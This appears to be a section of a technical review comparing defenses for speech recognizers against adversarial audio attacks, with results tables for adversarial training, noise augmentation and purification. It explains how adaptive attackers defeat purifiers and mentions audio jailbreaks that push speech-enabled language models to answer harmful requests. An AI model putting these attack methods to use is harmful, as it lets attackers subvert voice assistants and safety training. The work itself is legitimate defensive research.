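Every system was tested on the first 100 recordings of LibriSpeech's clean test set, against targeted attacks with full access to the defense. All the defended systems also add random noise to the input, with a standard deviation of 0.001, which is about 34 dB below speech at an RMS level of 0.05. The table gives ground-truth WER under PGD-7.

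| System | Clean | ε = 0.001 | ε = 0.01 | ε = 0.1 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Undefended | 4.5% | 25.9% | 63.6% | 95.7% |
| Noise only | 4.7% | 10.5% | 65.7% | 94.7% |
| Noise, denoiser trained on stored attacks | 5.0% | 5.9% | 40.6% | 92.6% |
| Noise, recognizer fine-tuned | 4.7% | 5.9% | 40.4% | 93.7% |
| Noise, both fine-tuned | 5.2% | 5.2% | 12.2% | 79.0% |
| Noise, only the denoiser fine-tuned | 5.6% | 6.4% | 10.3% | 65.3% |

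At 0.001, the added noise accounts for most of the improvement, and training accounts only for the drop in word error rate (WER) from 10.5% to about 6%. At 0.01, the noise does not help, so the gains come from training. Fine-tuning the recognizer alone cut WER by about a third. With a fine-tuned denoiser in front, WER fell to between 10% and 12%, still more than twice the normal rate.

(The paper's abstract has a misprint here. It gives an "increase" of 22.3% in ground-truth WER for the system in the last row. WER in fact fell by 22.3 percentage points, averaged over five budgets from 0.0001 to 0.2.)

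With 500 steps, the attacker did much better against some of these systems than against others.

| System | Ground-truth WER, ε = 0.01 | Target WER, ε = 0.01 | Ground-truth WER, ε = 0.1 | Target WER, ε = 0.1 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Undefended | 97.8% | 40.7% | 100.6% | 16.5% |
| Noise only | 101.4% | 16.4% | 101.2% | 17.2% |
| Noise, denoiser trained on stored attacks | 94.1% | 55.4% | 92.4% | 72.0% |
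| Noise, recognizer fine-tuned | 68.8% | 91.1% | 102.0% | 10.0% |
| Noise, both fine-tuned | 62.4% | 97.9% | 96.3% | 48.9% |
| Noise, only the denoiser fine-tuned | 25.4% | 100.1% | 82.8% | 93.2% |

At 0.01, target WER was above 90% for all three systems that Joshi and colleagues fine-tuned on fresh attacks, so the attacker failed to make them output the chosen sentence. The best system still made about one error for every four words, and the other two made more than six for every ten. A voice assistant using the best system would probably not carry out the attacker's command, but it might well fail to recognize its owner's commands too.

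The denoiser trained on stored attacks and the fine-tuned recognizer performed equally under PGD-7. Under PGD-500, the figures were 94% for the denoiser and 69% for the recognizer. The stored attacks were computed before the denoiser existed, so it was never trained against an attacker who knew about it.

The noise alone made the undefended recognizer easier to steer at 0.01, lowering target WER from 40.7% to 16.4%. Perhaps a little randomness at each step keeps the attack from settling on a perturbation that depends on exact sample values, as simulated rooms do for over-the-air attacks. The fairest comparison for the fine-tuned recognizer is the noise-only row, against which fine-tuning raised target WER by 75 points instead of 50.

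At a perturbation budget of 0.1, the ranking changed, and the fine-tuned recognizer was easier to steer than the undefended one, with a target WER of 10% against 16%. This budget is five times the largest used in training. At full size, the perturbation has four times the energy of speech at an RMS level of 0.05, so any listener would notice it. But the result shows that adversarial training can help an attacker who exceeds the training budget.

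One possible explanation is that training against PGD smooths the loss near each recording, which makes the gradient more accurate over longer distances. The FGSM results fit this. At 0.01, one large targeted step gave a ground-truth WER of 20.5% on the fine-tuned recognizer and 11.6% on the undefended one. However, the denoiser trained on stored attacks had a similar WER, 21.7%, without any training against fresh attacks, so smoothing can't be the whole explanation.

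### Why training only the denoiser did best

Joshi and colleagues froze the recognizer because they wanted to keep it from overfitting to attacks at the expense of ordinary speech, and because they expected the much smaller denoiser to need fewer passes through the data. Freezing didn't preserve accuracy on ordinary speech, as this system had the highest clean WER of all. The recognizer hadn't changed, so the denoiser evidently removed or distorted some of the speech.

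The second reason could explain part of the result under attack. If the fine-tuning was short, a small network may have made more progress in the same time. Joshi and colleagues don't report how long they fine-tuned each system, so this is hard to judge.

Freezing the recognizer also forces the denoiser to produce something close to normal speech, because that is all the recognizer has learned. When both networks are trained together, the denoiser may instead produce oddly altered audio that the recognizer learns to transcribe. This defense could hold up against the seven-step attacks used in training but fail against longer ones, which would fit the results. Increasing the attack from 7 to 500 steps at 0.01 raised WER from 12% to 62% when both networks had been trained together, and from 10% to 25% when the recognizer was frozen.

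Another possibility is gradient masking, in which a defense makes the gradients misleading without removing the harmful perturbations. A common warning sign is a one-step attack that does more damage than a many-step attack with the same budget. The frozen-recognizer system shows this sign at a budget of 0.1, where one-step FGSM gave a WER of 90% and PGD-7 gave only 65%. For the undefended recognizer, the figures were 75% and 96%. This evidence is weak because both attacks were designed to produce a target sentence rather than errors in general. FGSM also changes every sample by the full amount, so the loudness of the perturbation may have caused the errors.

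The system with both networks fine-tuned had a WER of only 21% under FGSM at 0.1, even though the perturbation was louder than the speech. Joshi and colleagues remark that random noise at that level would do serious damage. The FGSM perturbation was therefore probably less damaging than random noise, either because its gradient pointed the wrong way or because the denoiser had learned to remove its pattern. PGD-7 raised the same system's WER to 79%, so its first place in the paper's FGSM ranking is weak evidence of robustness.

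Two further tests would help settle the matter. The first is to compute perturbations on one of the three systems and play them to the others, which would get around misleading gradients in any one of them. The second is to run an untargeted attack for 500 steps. The best system's WER of 25% comes from an attack designed to produce a particular sentence, and an attack designed only to make the transcript wrong would probably raise it further.

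### One step instead of many

Adversarial training would take much less compute with a one-step inner attack. Huq and colleagues compared one-step and many-step training on a small CTC recognizer for LibriSpeech. They also tried two attacks that use the transcript differently.

Feature scattering ignores the transcript. It perturbs a whole batch of recordings so that the recognizer's outputs move as far as possible from its outputs for the clean batch. To measure the distance, it pairs clean outputs with perturbed ones in the cheapest possible way. The cost $C_{ij}$ of pairing clean output i with perturbed output j is one minus their cosine similarity, which is zero if the two point in the same direction. Huq and colleagues' own method, mixPGD, adds this distance to the CTC loss in the inner attack:

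$$L_{\mathrm{mix}} = L_{\mathrm{CTC}} + \min_{T} \sum_{i,j} T_{ij}\, C_{ij}$$

Here $T_{ij}$ is the share of clean output i that the matching assigns to perturbed output j. One reason to use the mixture is that a perturbation computed from the correct transcript can contain traces of that transcript, and a recognizer may learn to use those traces instead of learning to resist the attack.

The table shows WER for each kind of training attack. In the last column, Huq and colleagues computed the attack on a different recognizer.

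| Training attack | Clean | FGSM | PGD-100 | Transferred PGD-50 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 28.8% | 48.7% | 75.6% | 46.4% |
| FGSM | 33.7% | 40.2% | 40.5% | 34.1% |
| PGD | 33.2% | 39.2% | 41.0% | 33.3% |
| Feature scattering | 30.0% | 39.1% | 47.6% | 58.7% |
| mixPGD | 29.0% | 35.1% | 35.4% | 29.4% |

One-step FGSM training did as well as PGD training here, even against a 100-step attack (PGD-100). MixPGD did better than both, with almost no loss of accuracy on clean speech. When Huq and colleagues replaced the distance used in MixPGD with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of the difference between two probability distributions, WER under PGD-100 was 40.4%, no better than with FGSM training.

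The transferred attack harmed the recognizer trained with feature scattering more than the white-box attack did, and more than it harmed the undefended recognizer. Feature scattering is therefore weaker than its fairly good white-box result suggests. An attacker with the weights can also use transferred perturbations, so the true white-box WER must be at least 58.7%. PGD-100 failed to find these perturbations, probably because the gradients were misleading.

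These results may not carry over to practical attacks. The budget was ε = 0.00004. If that applies to a waveform scaled from −1 to 1, it is little more than one unit in a 16-bit file and gives an SNR of 62 dB for speech at an RMS level of 0.05. Joshi and colleagues' main test allowed perturbations 250 times as large. With a budget as small as 0.00004, a one-step attack may work nearly as well as one with many steps. With larger budgets, image researchers have seen one-step training fail suddenly, when a model learns to resist the one-step attack but loses nearly all its resistance to attacks with more steps.

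The training perturbations may also have been larger than the budget, ε. Huq and colleagues start each one from random noise with a standard deviation of 0.0001, which is 2.5 times ε, and their update rule as printed has no clipping. Their recognizer was also weak, getting more than one word in four wrong on clean speech.

### Training against a narrower attacker

Nafez and colleagues do not reduce computation, but they give the recognizer an easier task. They concentrate on defending against an attacker who knows only the public model from which a private one was fine-tuned. The defender can imitate this attacker by computing the training perturbations on the frozen public model. In principle, this could also reduce computation, because the public model never changes and the defender could compute each perturbation once and store it.

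Nafez and colleagues call this base adversarial fine-tuning. Their full method, TransferBreaker, alternates at random between perturbations computed from the public model alone and perturbations that mix the gradients of both models. In the mix, the share of the model being trained rises from 5% at the first step to 50% at the tenth. The method also adds a loss term that pulls the encoder's output for the perturbed recording toward the public model's output for the clean one. An epoch takes 1.8 times as long as with standard adversarial fine-tuning. The table gives WER for Whisper medium on Polish, under untargeted 50-step attacks at an SNR of 27 dB.

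| Training | Clean | Attack computed on the public model | White-box attack |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 9.6% | 86.7% | not reported |
| Standard adversarial fine-tuning | 12.9% | 44.0% | 57.0% |
| Attacks on the public model only | 11.0% | 22.4% | 65.8% |
| TransferBreaker | 12.0% | 24.2% | 57.5% |

Training on the public model's weaknesses halved the WER under the attack it was meant for and reduced clean accuracy less than standard adversarial training did, but it protected less well against attackers who knew more. An attacker with a substitute model trained the same way raised WER to 57.6%. TransferBreaker reduced that to 44.1%. Averaged over three recognizers and two languages, though, TransferBreaker was barely better than standard adversarial training against such an attacker, with a WER of 43.1% compared with 45.0%.

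Doubling the standard method's training from four epochs to eight lowered WER under the public-model attack only slightly, from 44.0% to 41.5%.

The white-box column has the most discouraging results so far for standard adversarial fine-tuning, with WERs between 54% and 62% across two recognizers and two languages. For speech at an RMS level of 0.05, an SNR of 27 dB corresponds to an ε of about 0.002. That is a fifth of the ε at which Joshi and colleagues' fine-tuned recognizer had a WER of 40% under PGD-7. The recognizers and languages differ, but much of the difference in WER probably comes from the attack, which took 50 steps and was aimed directly at spoiling the transcript.

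*Defending speech-enabled LLMs against adversarial jailbreak threats* (Alexos, Peri and colleagues, 2025) applies adversarial training to language models that take spoken questions, so that they refuse harmful requests even when an attacker perturbs the audio. The researchers alternated one epoch of adversarial training with one of ordinary question answering. Only the four hours of harmful questions needed attacks, so they had enough compute for 30 to 50 steps per attack. A speech recognizer has no such small set of dangerous inputs, because an attacker can hide a command in any recording. Under attack, the larger of the two language models gave safe answers 71.2% of the time, compared with 48.5% after ordinary safety training. The test had only 66 questions, and a language model graded the answers.

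### The cost in clean accuracy

Every training method made the models somewhat worse at recognizing clean speech. The table also includes four versions of Whisper small that Liao and colleagues trained with different adversarial methods to test newer attacks.

| Recipe | Clean WER, ordinary training | Clean WER, adversarial training | Relative increase |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Joshi and colleagues, recognizer fine-tuned | 4.5% | 4.7% | 4% |
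| Joshi and colleagues, both fine-tuned | 4.5% | 5.2% | 15% |
| Joshi and colleagues, only the denoiser fine-tuned | 4.5% | 5.6% | 25% |
| Huq and colleagues, PGD | 28.8% | 33.2% | 15% |
| Huq and colleagues, mixPGD | 28.8% | 29.0% | 1% |
| Nafez and colleagues, standard, average | 16.4% | 20.3% | 24% |
| Nafez and colleagues, TransferBreaker, average | 16.4% | 18.9% | 15% |
| Liao and colleagues, four methods | 4.8% | 5.7–5.9% | 20–23% |

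The smallest differences may be due to chance. Joshi and colleagues measured the clean WER of their fine-tuned recognizer twice and got 4.73% and 4.97%. The added noise differs from run to run, which probably explains the gap. This gap is larger than the apparent increase in clean WER from training. LibriSpeech's test recordings average about 20 words, so a difference of 0.2 percentage points on 100 recordings is about four words.

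Word error rate (WER) may also make adversarial training look more harmful than it is. Huq and colleagues' PGD-trained recognizer got more words wrong than the undefended one but fewer characters (10.6% versus 11.3%). Its mistakes were smaller and spread over more words, which might be less of a problem for someone reading the transcript than for a voice assistant.

Nafez and colleagues' results also show that a company adapting a public model to its own language can lower clean WER with adversarial fine-tuning, but by less than with ordinary fine-tuning. The public models had an average clean WER of 24.5% before any fine-tuning. Ordinary fine-tuning lowered that to 16.4% and standard adversarial fine-tuning to 20.3%, so the defense gave up nearly half of the improvement. Adversarial fine-tuning still improved on the public model in all twelve combinations of recognizer and language, but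 how far it fell short of ordinary fine-tuning varied widely. On Portuguese, using adversarial instead of ordinary fine-tuning raised clean WER from 12.6% to 12.9% for Whisper large-v3-turbo and from 19.8% to 26.4% for wav2vec 2.0.

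## Adversarial examples as training data for noisy speech

Speech engineers have also trained recognizers on adversarial examples to reduce errors in traffic, in cafés and on poor microphones. This method, called adversarial augmentation, involves no attacker. The perturbation doesn't have to be inaudible or even correspond to a possible waveform, and one gradient step may be enough to compute it. The method works if it lowers word error rate on naturally noisy recordings, but that improvement doesn't show whether the recognizer can resist an attack.

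### Why a computed perturbation might teach more than random noise

Engineers usually prepare a recognizer for noisy places by mixing noise into the training speech. The recognizer may learn little from much of that noise, because random changes mostly cancel out. In Goodfellow and colleagues' linear model, the effect of a gradient-based perturbation grows with the number of inputs, n, but the typical effect of a perturbation with random signs grows only with √n. In *Training Augmentation with Adversarial Examples for Robust Speech Recognition*, Sun, Yeh and colleagues (2018) trained a network with 440 inputs, from 40 frequency bands over 11 frames. If that network were linear, a gradient-based perturbation would change its output about 21 times as much as a perturbation of the same size with random signs.

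Real recognizers show a similar gap between random noise and adversarial perturbations. Prescott, Lertpetchpun and Narayanan (2026), in *Attack-Dependent Robustness of Neural Audio Codecs for Adversarial ASR*, compared random noise with 100-step PGD on audiobook speech. Noise with each sample between −0.01 and 0.01 raised the WER of Whisper base from 5.3% to 5.6%, while PGD within the same limits raised it to 82.1%. For a wav2vec 2.0 model, noise raised WER from 3.9% to 4.4% and PGD to 23.2%. Doubling the size of the noise raised WER only to 6.1% for Whisper and 5.2% for wav2vec 2.0, so the gap isn't explained by the fact that PGD perturbations tend to have more energy than random noise within the same limits.

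It is less obvious why a perturbation that sounds nothing like a bus should help a recognizer on a bus. A derivation by Nafez and colleagues suggests an answer. For a small ε, the worst loss within an L-infinity budget is approximately

$$\max_{\lVert\delta\rVert_\infty \le \varepsilon} L(\theta, x+\delta, y) \;\approx\; L(\theta, x, y) + \varepsilon\,\lVert\nabla_x L(\theta, x, y)\rVert_1$$

The last term is ε times the sum of the absolute values of the gradient. Training on FGSM examples therefore penalizes sensitivity to every input feature. Under the approximation, any other change of at most ε per feature, including one caused by traffic noise, can raise the loss by no more than that term. But real noise often changes the features by far more than ε, especially in quiet moments, and the approximation then fails, so experiments are needed to determine whether the method helps.

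### One extra update per batch

Sun and colleagues used a hybrid recognizer, an older design in which a neural network chooses among about 2,000 labels for each frame. Each frame has its own correct label, so attacking this network is like attacking an image classifier. FGSM is much better suited to that task than to forcing a recognizer to output a whole sentence.

After the usual weight update for each batch, FGSM was applied to the features, and the weights were updated again on the altered features with the original labels. This takes two to three times as much compute as ordinary training, depending on whether the first update also supplies the gradient for the features.

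They tested the method on Aurora-4, a collection of read Wall Street Journal sentences with six kinds of simulated noise and two kinds of microphone. The ordinary training set already included noisy speech, so any improvement was beyond what standard noise augmentation provided. They chose ε = 0.3 using separate development recordings.

| Test condition | Recordings | Ordinary training | With adversarial examples | Relative change |
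| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Clean | 330 | 3.21% | 3.51% | +9% |
| Noise | 1,980 | 6.08% | 5.84% | −4% |
| Different microphone | 330 | 6.41% | 5.79% | −10% |
| Noise and different microphone | 1,980 | 18.11% | 14.75% | −19% |
| All | 4,620 | 11.05% | 9.49% | −14% |

More than nine-tenths of the overall improvement came from recordings with both noise and a different microphone. A microphone makes each frequency band stronger or weaker by a roughly constant factor, which adds a constant to the logarithm of the band's energy. FGSM also shifts each band's value by a fixed amount, although the direction varies from frame to frame. This similarity may be why the method helped more when the microphone differed than with noise alone.

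Sun and colleagues then combined the method with teacher-student training, in which a teacher network learns from clean recordings and a student network trains on noisy copies of them. The student learns to match both the correct labels and the teacher's output probabilities. This lowered average WER to 9.70% without adversarial examples and 8.50% with them. Replacing the gradient's signs with random ones, while keeping the perturbation size and the amount of extra data the same, lowered WER only to 9.48%, less than a fifth of the improvement from adversarial examples. Random signs also raised WER on clean speech from 2.86% to 3.62%, compared with 3.08% for adversarial examples. This comparison is the study's best evidence that the direction of the perturbation matters.

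The gains were smaller on CHiME-4, a collection of speech recorded on a tablet in buses, cafés, pedestrian areas and streets. WER fell from 30.55% to 28.82% on real recordings and from 26.57% to 25.16% on simulated ones, a relative improvement of 5% to 6%. Among the real recordings, those from buses had the highest error rate and improved the most, from 43.95% to 41.00%, while those from streets improved only from 18.68% to 18.23%. The best ε here was 0.1, and the gains were consistent only when ε was below about 0.25.

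Sun and colleagues didn't attack any of these recognizers, so the results can't show whether they became harder to fool.

### Attention models and pretrained recognizers

In *Audio Adversarial Examples for Robust Hybrid CTC/Attention Speech Recognition* (2020), Kürzinger, Chavez Rosas and colleagues applied one-step FGSM to a recognizer that combines a CTC output with an attention decoder. They computed gradients over short, overlapping stretches of the text, because summing the gradient over the whole sentence can weaken a perturbation that would make the decoder fail at one point. They also computed the perturbation from the recognizer's own transcript, to keep traces of the correct transcript out of the training examples.

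On recorded talks, WER fell from 18.6% to 16.5%. The baseline's WER was 18.3% when it also used a language model, and the paper's figure of about 10% comes from that comparison. WER fell from 21.3% to 18.7% with faint white noise (an SNR of 30 dB), but only from 68.3% to 65.8% with loud white noise (5 dB). Sun and colleagues had found the largest gains under the hardest conditions, but their training data contained noise like that in the tests. Adversarial examples may therefore work better when added to suitable noisy recordings than when used in place of them.

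The comparison is also flawed because the two networks differed in size. The baseline had 50 million parameters and the adversarially trained network had 14 million, and Kürzinger and colleagues report no results for the smaller network with ordinary training. They trained for ten epochs and, only in the last five, added adversarial examples to about one batch in twenty. Some of the 10% may well come from the change of network. On one-step adversarial examples, WER fell from 89.9% to 58.6%, but the recognizer had trained on the same kind of attack, so this is weak evidence of robustness to attacks with more steps.

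In *Adversarial regularization for attention based end-to-end robust speech recognition*, Sun, Guo and colleagues (2019) reported larger gains for an attention-based Mandarin model. They tried FGSM and a method that penalizes the model when small changes to a recording alter its output probabilities. On AISHELL-1, character errors fell by 18.4% on noisy speech and 16.7% on clean speech. With the larger AISHELL-2 training set, they fell by 7.0% to 12.2%. The similar gains on clean and noisy speech suggest that the adversarial examples mostly reduced overfitting, which more training data also reduces.

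Adversarial examples may bring small gains to recognizers pretrained on large amounts of speech. *Robust Automatic Speech Recognition via WavAugment Guided Phoneme Adversarial Training* (Qi, Chen and colleagues, 2023) compares several methods on SpeechLM, a pretrained model fine-tuned on 100 hours of audiobooks. It tests them on CHiME-4 and seven other collections, including meetings, talks and company earnings calls.

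| Fine-tuning method | WER on CHiME-4 | Average WER on the other seven |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Masking parts of the spectrum | 45.5% | 33.5% |
| The 2018 adversarial method | 46.1% | 33.4% |
| Noise, echo and other ordinary distortions | 35.7% | 33.8% |
| WAPAT | 32.7% | 32.6% |

The 2018 method did no better than masking random blocks of the spectrum, a common augmentation that takes little compute. On CHiME-4, its error rate was ten points higher than with ordinary noise training. Qi and colleagues describe it as perturbing the waveform, whereas the original perturbed the features, so they may not have reproduced it exactly. The size of the method's gain over plain fine-tuning is also uncertain. The paper reports averages of 36.24% with the method and 36.47% without it, but the method's results on the eight collections average 35.0%, and the paper doesn't list separate results for plain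 fine-tuning.

WAPAT, the method the paper proposes, did best. It perturbs an internal representation of speech sounds instead of the audio, using a single gradient step. This step is meant to raise the CTC loss while keeping the recognizer's predictions close to those for a copy of the same recording with noise, echo or another ordinary distortion. Without the distorted copy, the reported average rose from 32.58% to 35.18%. Adversarial training can therefore still help a pretrained recognizer, but in this case most of the gain also depended on ordinary distortions.

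More recent work on noisy speech uses ordinary noise. *Design of the IBM Granite 5.0 TurboCTC ASR Model* describes fine-tuning on clean and distorted copies of each recording, with noise at SNRs from −5 to 20 dB. The developers then blended the weights from before and after this step to preserve accuracy on clean speech. The recognizers ranked in the top ten for accuracy on a leaderboard for noisy and distant speech. *ASR Under Noise* (2025) fine-tuned Whisper on Javanese and Sundanese and tested it with types of background sound absent from training. In one comparison, noise-aware training reduced the WER of Whisper large-v3 from 79.91% to 41.37%.

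Neither work tried adversarial examples, and there seems to be no published test of adversarial augmentation on a recognizer of this size. Nafez and colleagues did train large recognizers on adversarial examples, but to protect them against attacks, and these recognizers made more errors on clean speech than ordinarily fine-tuned ones. So the gains from 2018 to 2020 are a poor guide to what a developer should expect now.

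### Whether noise training helps against attacks

If adversarial examples can improve recognition in noise, training on noisy speech might also make a recognizer harder to attack, and adding noise takes almost no extra work. Pizzi, Pizarro and Fischer (2024), in *Reassessing Noise Augmentation Methods in the Context of Adversarial Speech*, trained three versions of each of four recognizer designs on 100 hours of audiobooks. One version had no augmentation, one had small speed changes, and one had speed changes, background noise and echoes. They then computed 300 targeted adversarial examples against every version, using Carlini and Wagner's attack with up to 3,000 steps.

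The table compares no augmentation with the full set. The first attention model uses 5,000 word pieces and the second 1,000.

| Recognizer | WER on noisy speech | Attack success | Steps to first success | Segmental SNR of attack |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Attention model 1 | 19.5% → 11.5% | 88.3% → 74.0% | 454 → 479 | 9.3 → 6.7 dB |
| Attention model 2 | 21.1% → 14.4% | 98.3% → 96.0% | 107 → 186 | 19.4 → 15.9 dB |
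| Transformer | 19.9% → 18.9% | 100% → 100% | 19 → 20 | 28.9 → 27.6 dB |
| wav2vec 2.0 | 5.4% → 5.1% | 100% → 100% | 155 → 158 | 18.5 → 18.3 dB |

With augmentation, attacks on the two attention models needed perturbations with roughly twice the energy and failed somewhat more often. The other two designs performed about the same as before, both under attack and on noisy speech. Pizzi and colleagues' conclusion that augmentation improved robustness "across the board" is therefore too strong.

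One result raises doubts even about the attention models. When wav2vec 2.0 was trained with speed changes alone, the attack needed 343 steps and a perturbation 4.5 dB louder. Adding noise and echoes to the training returned both figures to their levels without augmentation. It is hard to see why more augmentation would cancel the benefit of less. Chance differences between training runs could explain it, and if so, they could also explain a 3 dB change in the attention models. Pizzi and colleagues' significance tests don't rule this out, because they compare 300 attacks on one trained model with 300 on another, rather than repeated training runs.

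Results from Whisper suggest that training on noisy speech does little to protect a model against adversarial attacks. Olivier and Raj found that Whisper handled white noise far better than a similar transformer trained only on audiobooks, but was no more resistant to an untargeted attack. Ordinary fine-tuning on more speech doesn't seem to solve the problem either. Nafez and colleagues found that attacks computed on a public model still worked on versions of it fine-tuned on up to 1,000 hours of speech.

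*Speech Robust Bench* (Shah, Solans and colleagues, 2025) compared many more recognizers under 114 conditions, including accents, distant microphones, sound effects and attacks. The table shows six of its English results. All figures except clean WER are increases over clean speech. The attack columns are in percentage points. The column for other distortions divides each increase by an estimate of how much the distortion harms sound quality, so it is useful only for ranking the recognizers.

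| Recognizer | Clean WER | Other distortions | Attack on each recording | One perturbation for all recordings |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Whisper large-v2 | 8.0% | 13.0 | 53.6 | 6.2 |
| Parakeet CTC 1.1B | 6.0% | 15.9 | 71.2 | 8.4 |
| Canary 1B | 6.0% | 17.5 | 61.7 | 14.8 |
| HuBERT XL | 8.4% | 33.5 | 36.8 | 13.9 |
| Whisper base | 9.6% | 33.6 | 88.5 | 2.7 |
| wav2vec 2.0 large | 9.7% | 42.4 | 31.1 | 16.6 |

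Of these six models, wav2vec 2.0 large performed worst on ordinary distortions and best against attacks computed for each recording. A recognizer's performance in noise was therefore a poor guide to its resistance to such attacks. But Whisper base did badly on both, and Whisper large-v2 did better on both, so improving robustness to noise doesn't necessarily reduce robustness to attacks. Shah and colleagues also found that larger models tended to be more robust, while the amount of training data had only a minor effect.

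The ranking changed again for universal perturbations. Wav2vec 2.0 large did worst of the six models, and both Whisper models did well. A perturbation that has to work on every recording can't be tailored to any one of them, so it may act more like ordinary noise. Even this resemblance is loose, since Whisper base did best of the six despite its weakness against other distortions.

Shah and colleagues report that CTC models were the most robust to attacks as a group, although CTC outputs were easier to attack than attention decoders in the targeted tests described earlier. The attacker's goal may explain the difference, because a single wrong token can spoil an attention decoder's transcript. But Parakeet CTC was among the most vulnerable models, so output design can't be the whole explanation.

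### Average noise and worst-case noise

Under the linear model, noise training could help a little without making a recognizer safe. For one second of audio with 16,000 samples, an attack would do as much damage as random noise with about 126 (√16,000) times its amplitude, a difference of 42 dB. A recognizer that can barely handle white noise as loud as the speech (0 dB) would therefore barely handle attacks at an SNR of about 42 dB, which are extremely faint. Whisper happens to come close to this, with similar error rates for white noise at 0 dB and an attack at 40 dB.

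In a linear model, training on random noise shrinks the weights, which also reduces the damage an attack can do. The gain of about 3 dB in Pizzi and colleagues' attention models would fit this explanation. However, a real network can become less sensitive in most directions but stay highly sensitive in a few that random noise almost never hits. The comparison between Whisper and the audiobook model looks like an example.

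The studies also differ in ways that could hide a small effect. Pizzi and colleagues changed only the augmentation within each design, but they tested only targeted attacks. Shah and colleagues used untargeted attacks, but their recognizers differ in design, size and training data, and any of these could outweigh a difference of 3 dB. Noise training might make it harder to force a model to output a particular sentence without making it harder to spoil a transcript. Olivier and Raj's targeted results weakly support this idea. Their attack succeeded on every recording for the audiobook model and on 53% for the multilingual Whisper small, but on 82% for the English-only version. The samples were also very small.

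Researchers could separate these explanations by training one design several times at each level of noise augmentation, and training further copies on FGSM and PGD examples. They would then measure how loud targeted and untargeted attacks must be to reach a given error rate, and check whether the results vary more between training methods than between repeated runs. If noise training consistently raised the required loudness by about 3 dB for both kinds of attack, Pizzi and colleagues would be right that it helps, and Whisper's weakness would show only that the benefit is small. If it raised the loudness only for targeted attacks, the attacker's goal would explain the conflicting findings. The copies trained on FGSM examples would also show whether the method Sun and colleagues used for noisy speech protects against attacks.

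## Cleaning the audio before recognition

Purification means processing a recording to remove an attacker's perturbation before the recognizer transcribes it. Detection only flags the recording as suspicious, so a voice assistant with a detector can refuse a command but still has no correct transcript of what its owner said. A purifier has to produce audio that the recognizer can transcribe correctly.

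Purification's main advantage is that it doesn't change the recognizer. One purifier can in principle serve any recognizer that accepts audio, whereas a developer has to repeat adversarial training for every new recognizer. Most purifiers also need no examples of attacks, so the developer doesn't have to choose a perturbation budget for training.

*De-AntiFake* (2025), a paper on voice cloning, distinguishes purifiers that transform the audio, for example by filtering or compressing it, from those that use a trained model to reconstruct it. It describes the transformations as easy to use but ineffective. Reconstruction has given better results, though many of them come from tests with short attacks or on tasks much simpler than transcription.

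### How to attack a purifier

Write g for the purifier and f for the recognizer. An attacker who doesn't know about the purifier computes a perturbation against f alone. An adaptive attacker works on the combination f(g(x)), whose gradient follows from the chain rule:

$$\nabla_x L\big(f(g(x)),\, p\big) = J_g(x)^{\top}\, \nabla_z L\big(f(z),\, p\big)\Big|_{z=g(x)}$$

The matrix $J_g$ records how each sample of the purifier's output changes with each sample of its input. If the purifier is a neural network, standard software can compute this product exactly.

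Some purifiers have no useful gradient. For example, a purifier that rounds every sample to the nearest multiple of 256 gives the same output after almost any tiny change to the input, so its gradient is zero nearly everywhere. The attacker can still run the real purifier on the forward pass and replace $J_g$ with the identity matrix on the backward pass. This works if the purifier's output is close to its input, because a change to the output that would help the attack then usually helps when made to the input too.

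The shortcut can fail when the output sounds the same but its samples differ. Suppose a purifier delays the audio by half a millisecond, which nobody would hear. A 1,000 Hz component of the perturbation then arrives half a cycle late, so its sign is reversed and it does the opposite of what the attacker intended. The attacker then needs a better approximation of the purifier for the backward pass. If the purifier adds random noise, the attacker should also average the gradient over several runs.

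*On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020), which re-examines published defenses, suggests two ways to spot a weak test. An attack designed for the defense should do much better than one that ignores it, and an attack with no limit on loudness should always succeed eventually. If either condition fails, the attack is probably flawed, and its results are weak evidence of how well the defense works.

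### Compression and filtering

Masked attacks hide their perturbations among the sounds that MP3 compression discards. Andronic, Kürzinger and colleagues tested MP3 as a defense in *MP3 Compression To Diminish Adversarial Noise in End-to-End Speech Recognition* (2020). They used a recognizer trained on 130 hours of volunteers' speech. They perturbed its features with one-step FGSM, converted the features back into sound, and compressed the sound to 24 kilobits per second.

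The character error rate, which counts wrong characters instead of words, was 17.8% on clean speech and 70.5% on the perturbed features. Converting the features into sound lowered it to 62.2%, and MP3 compression lowered it further to 57.4%. The paper reports a relative reduction of about 19%, but nearly two-thirds of that came from the conversion. MP3 compression removed only about five points and left the error rate at more than three times its level on clean speech, even though the attack took only one step and did not account for the compression.

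Compression also made ordinary noisy speech harder to recognize. With white noise at an SNR of 10 dB, MP3 raised the character error rate from 32.7% to 51.2%. Faint low-pitched noise at 30 dB had almost no effect by itself, but MP3 raised the error rate on those recordings from 17.9% to 25.3%. MP3 therefore probably raises the error rate on clean speech by about seven points for a recognizer that was not trained on MP3 audio. A recognizer trained on audio compressed to the same bitrate had an error rate of 20.2% on clean speech.

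By 2018, Carlini and Wagner had already produced targeted adversarial examples that survived MP3 compression. When computing gradients, they treated the compression as if it left the audio unchanged. The distortion was about 15 dB higher than for examples that didn't have to survive compression, or more than five times the amplitude.

Simpler transformations have the same weakness. In *Characterizing Audio Adversarial Examples Using Temporal Dependency*, Yang, Li and colleagues (2018) tried rounding the samples, smoothing them and halving the sampling rate. Against Carlini and Wagner's original attack, rounding to multiples of 256 cut errors to 28% of their previous level on audiobook speech, but only to 74% on Common Voice. It also increased errors on clean Common Voice recordings by 56%. The protection failed when Yang and colleagues used an attack that took the transformations into account.

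Rounding can magnify a perturbation. When samples are rounded to the nearest multiple of 256, a sample of 120 becomes 0, but if the attacker adds 9, it becomes 256. An attacker who knows the rounding rule can look for samples near a point where the rounded value changes.

### Rebuilding speech from a compact description

A purifier can also reduce the recording to a short description of the speech and synthesize new audio from it. The attacker then has to change something the description retains. *WaveGuard* (Hussain, Neekhara and colleagues, 2021) tested two such methods as part of a detector. One keeps only the energy in 80 mel bands. It discards the phase, which is the position of each wave in its cycle, so it has to estimate a new phase to rebuild the waveform.

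The other method, linear predictive coding (LPC), models each sample as a weighted sum of earlier samples plus an excitation e:

$$x(n) = \sum_{k=1}^{20} a_k\, x(n-k) + e(n)$$

The coefficients $a_k$ describe the resonances of the vocal tract during a 25-millisecond window, and the excitation represents the sound from the vocal cords. WaveGuard keeps the coefficients and replaces the excitation with random noise. This preserves most of the differences between speech sounds but loses the pitch.

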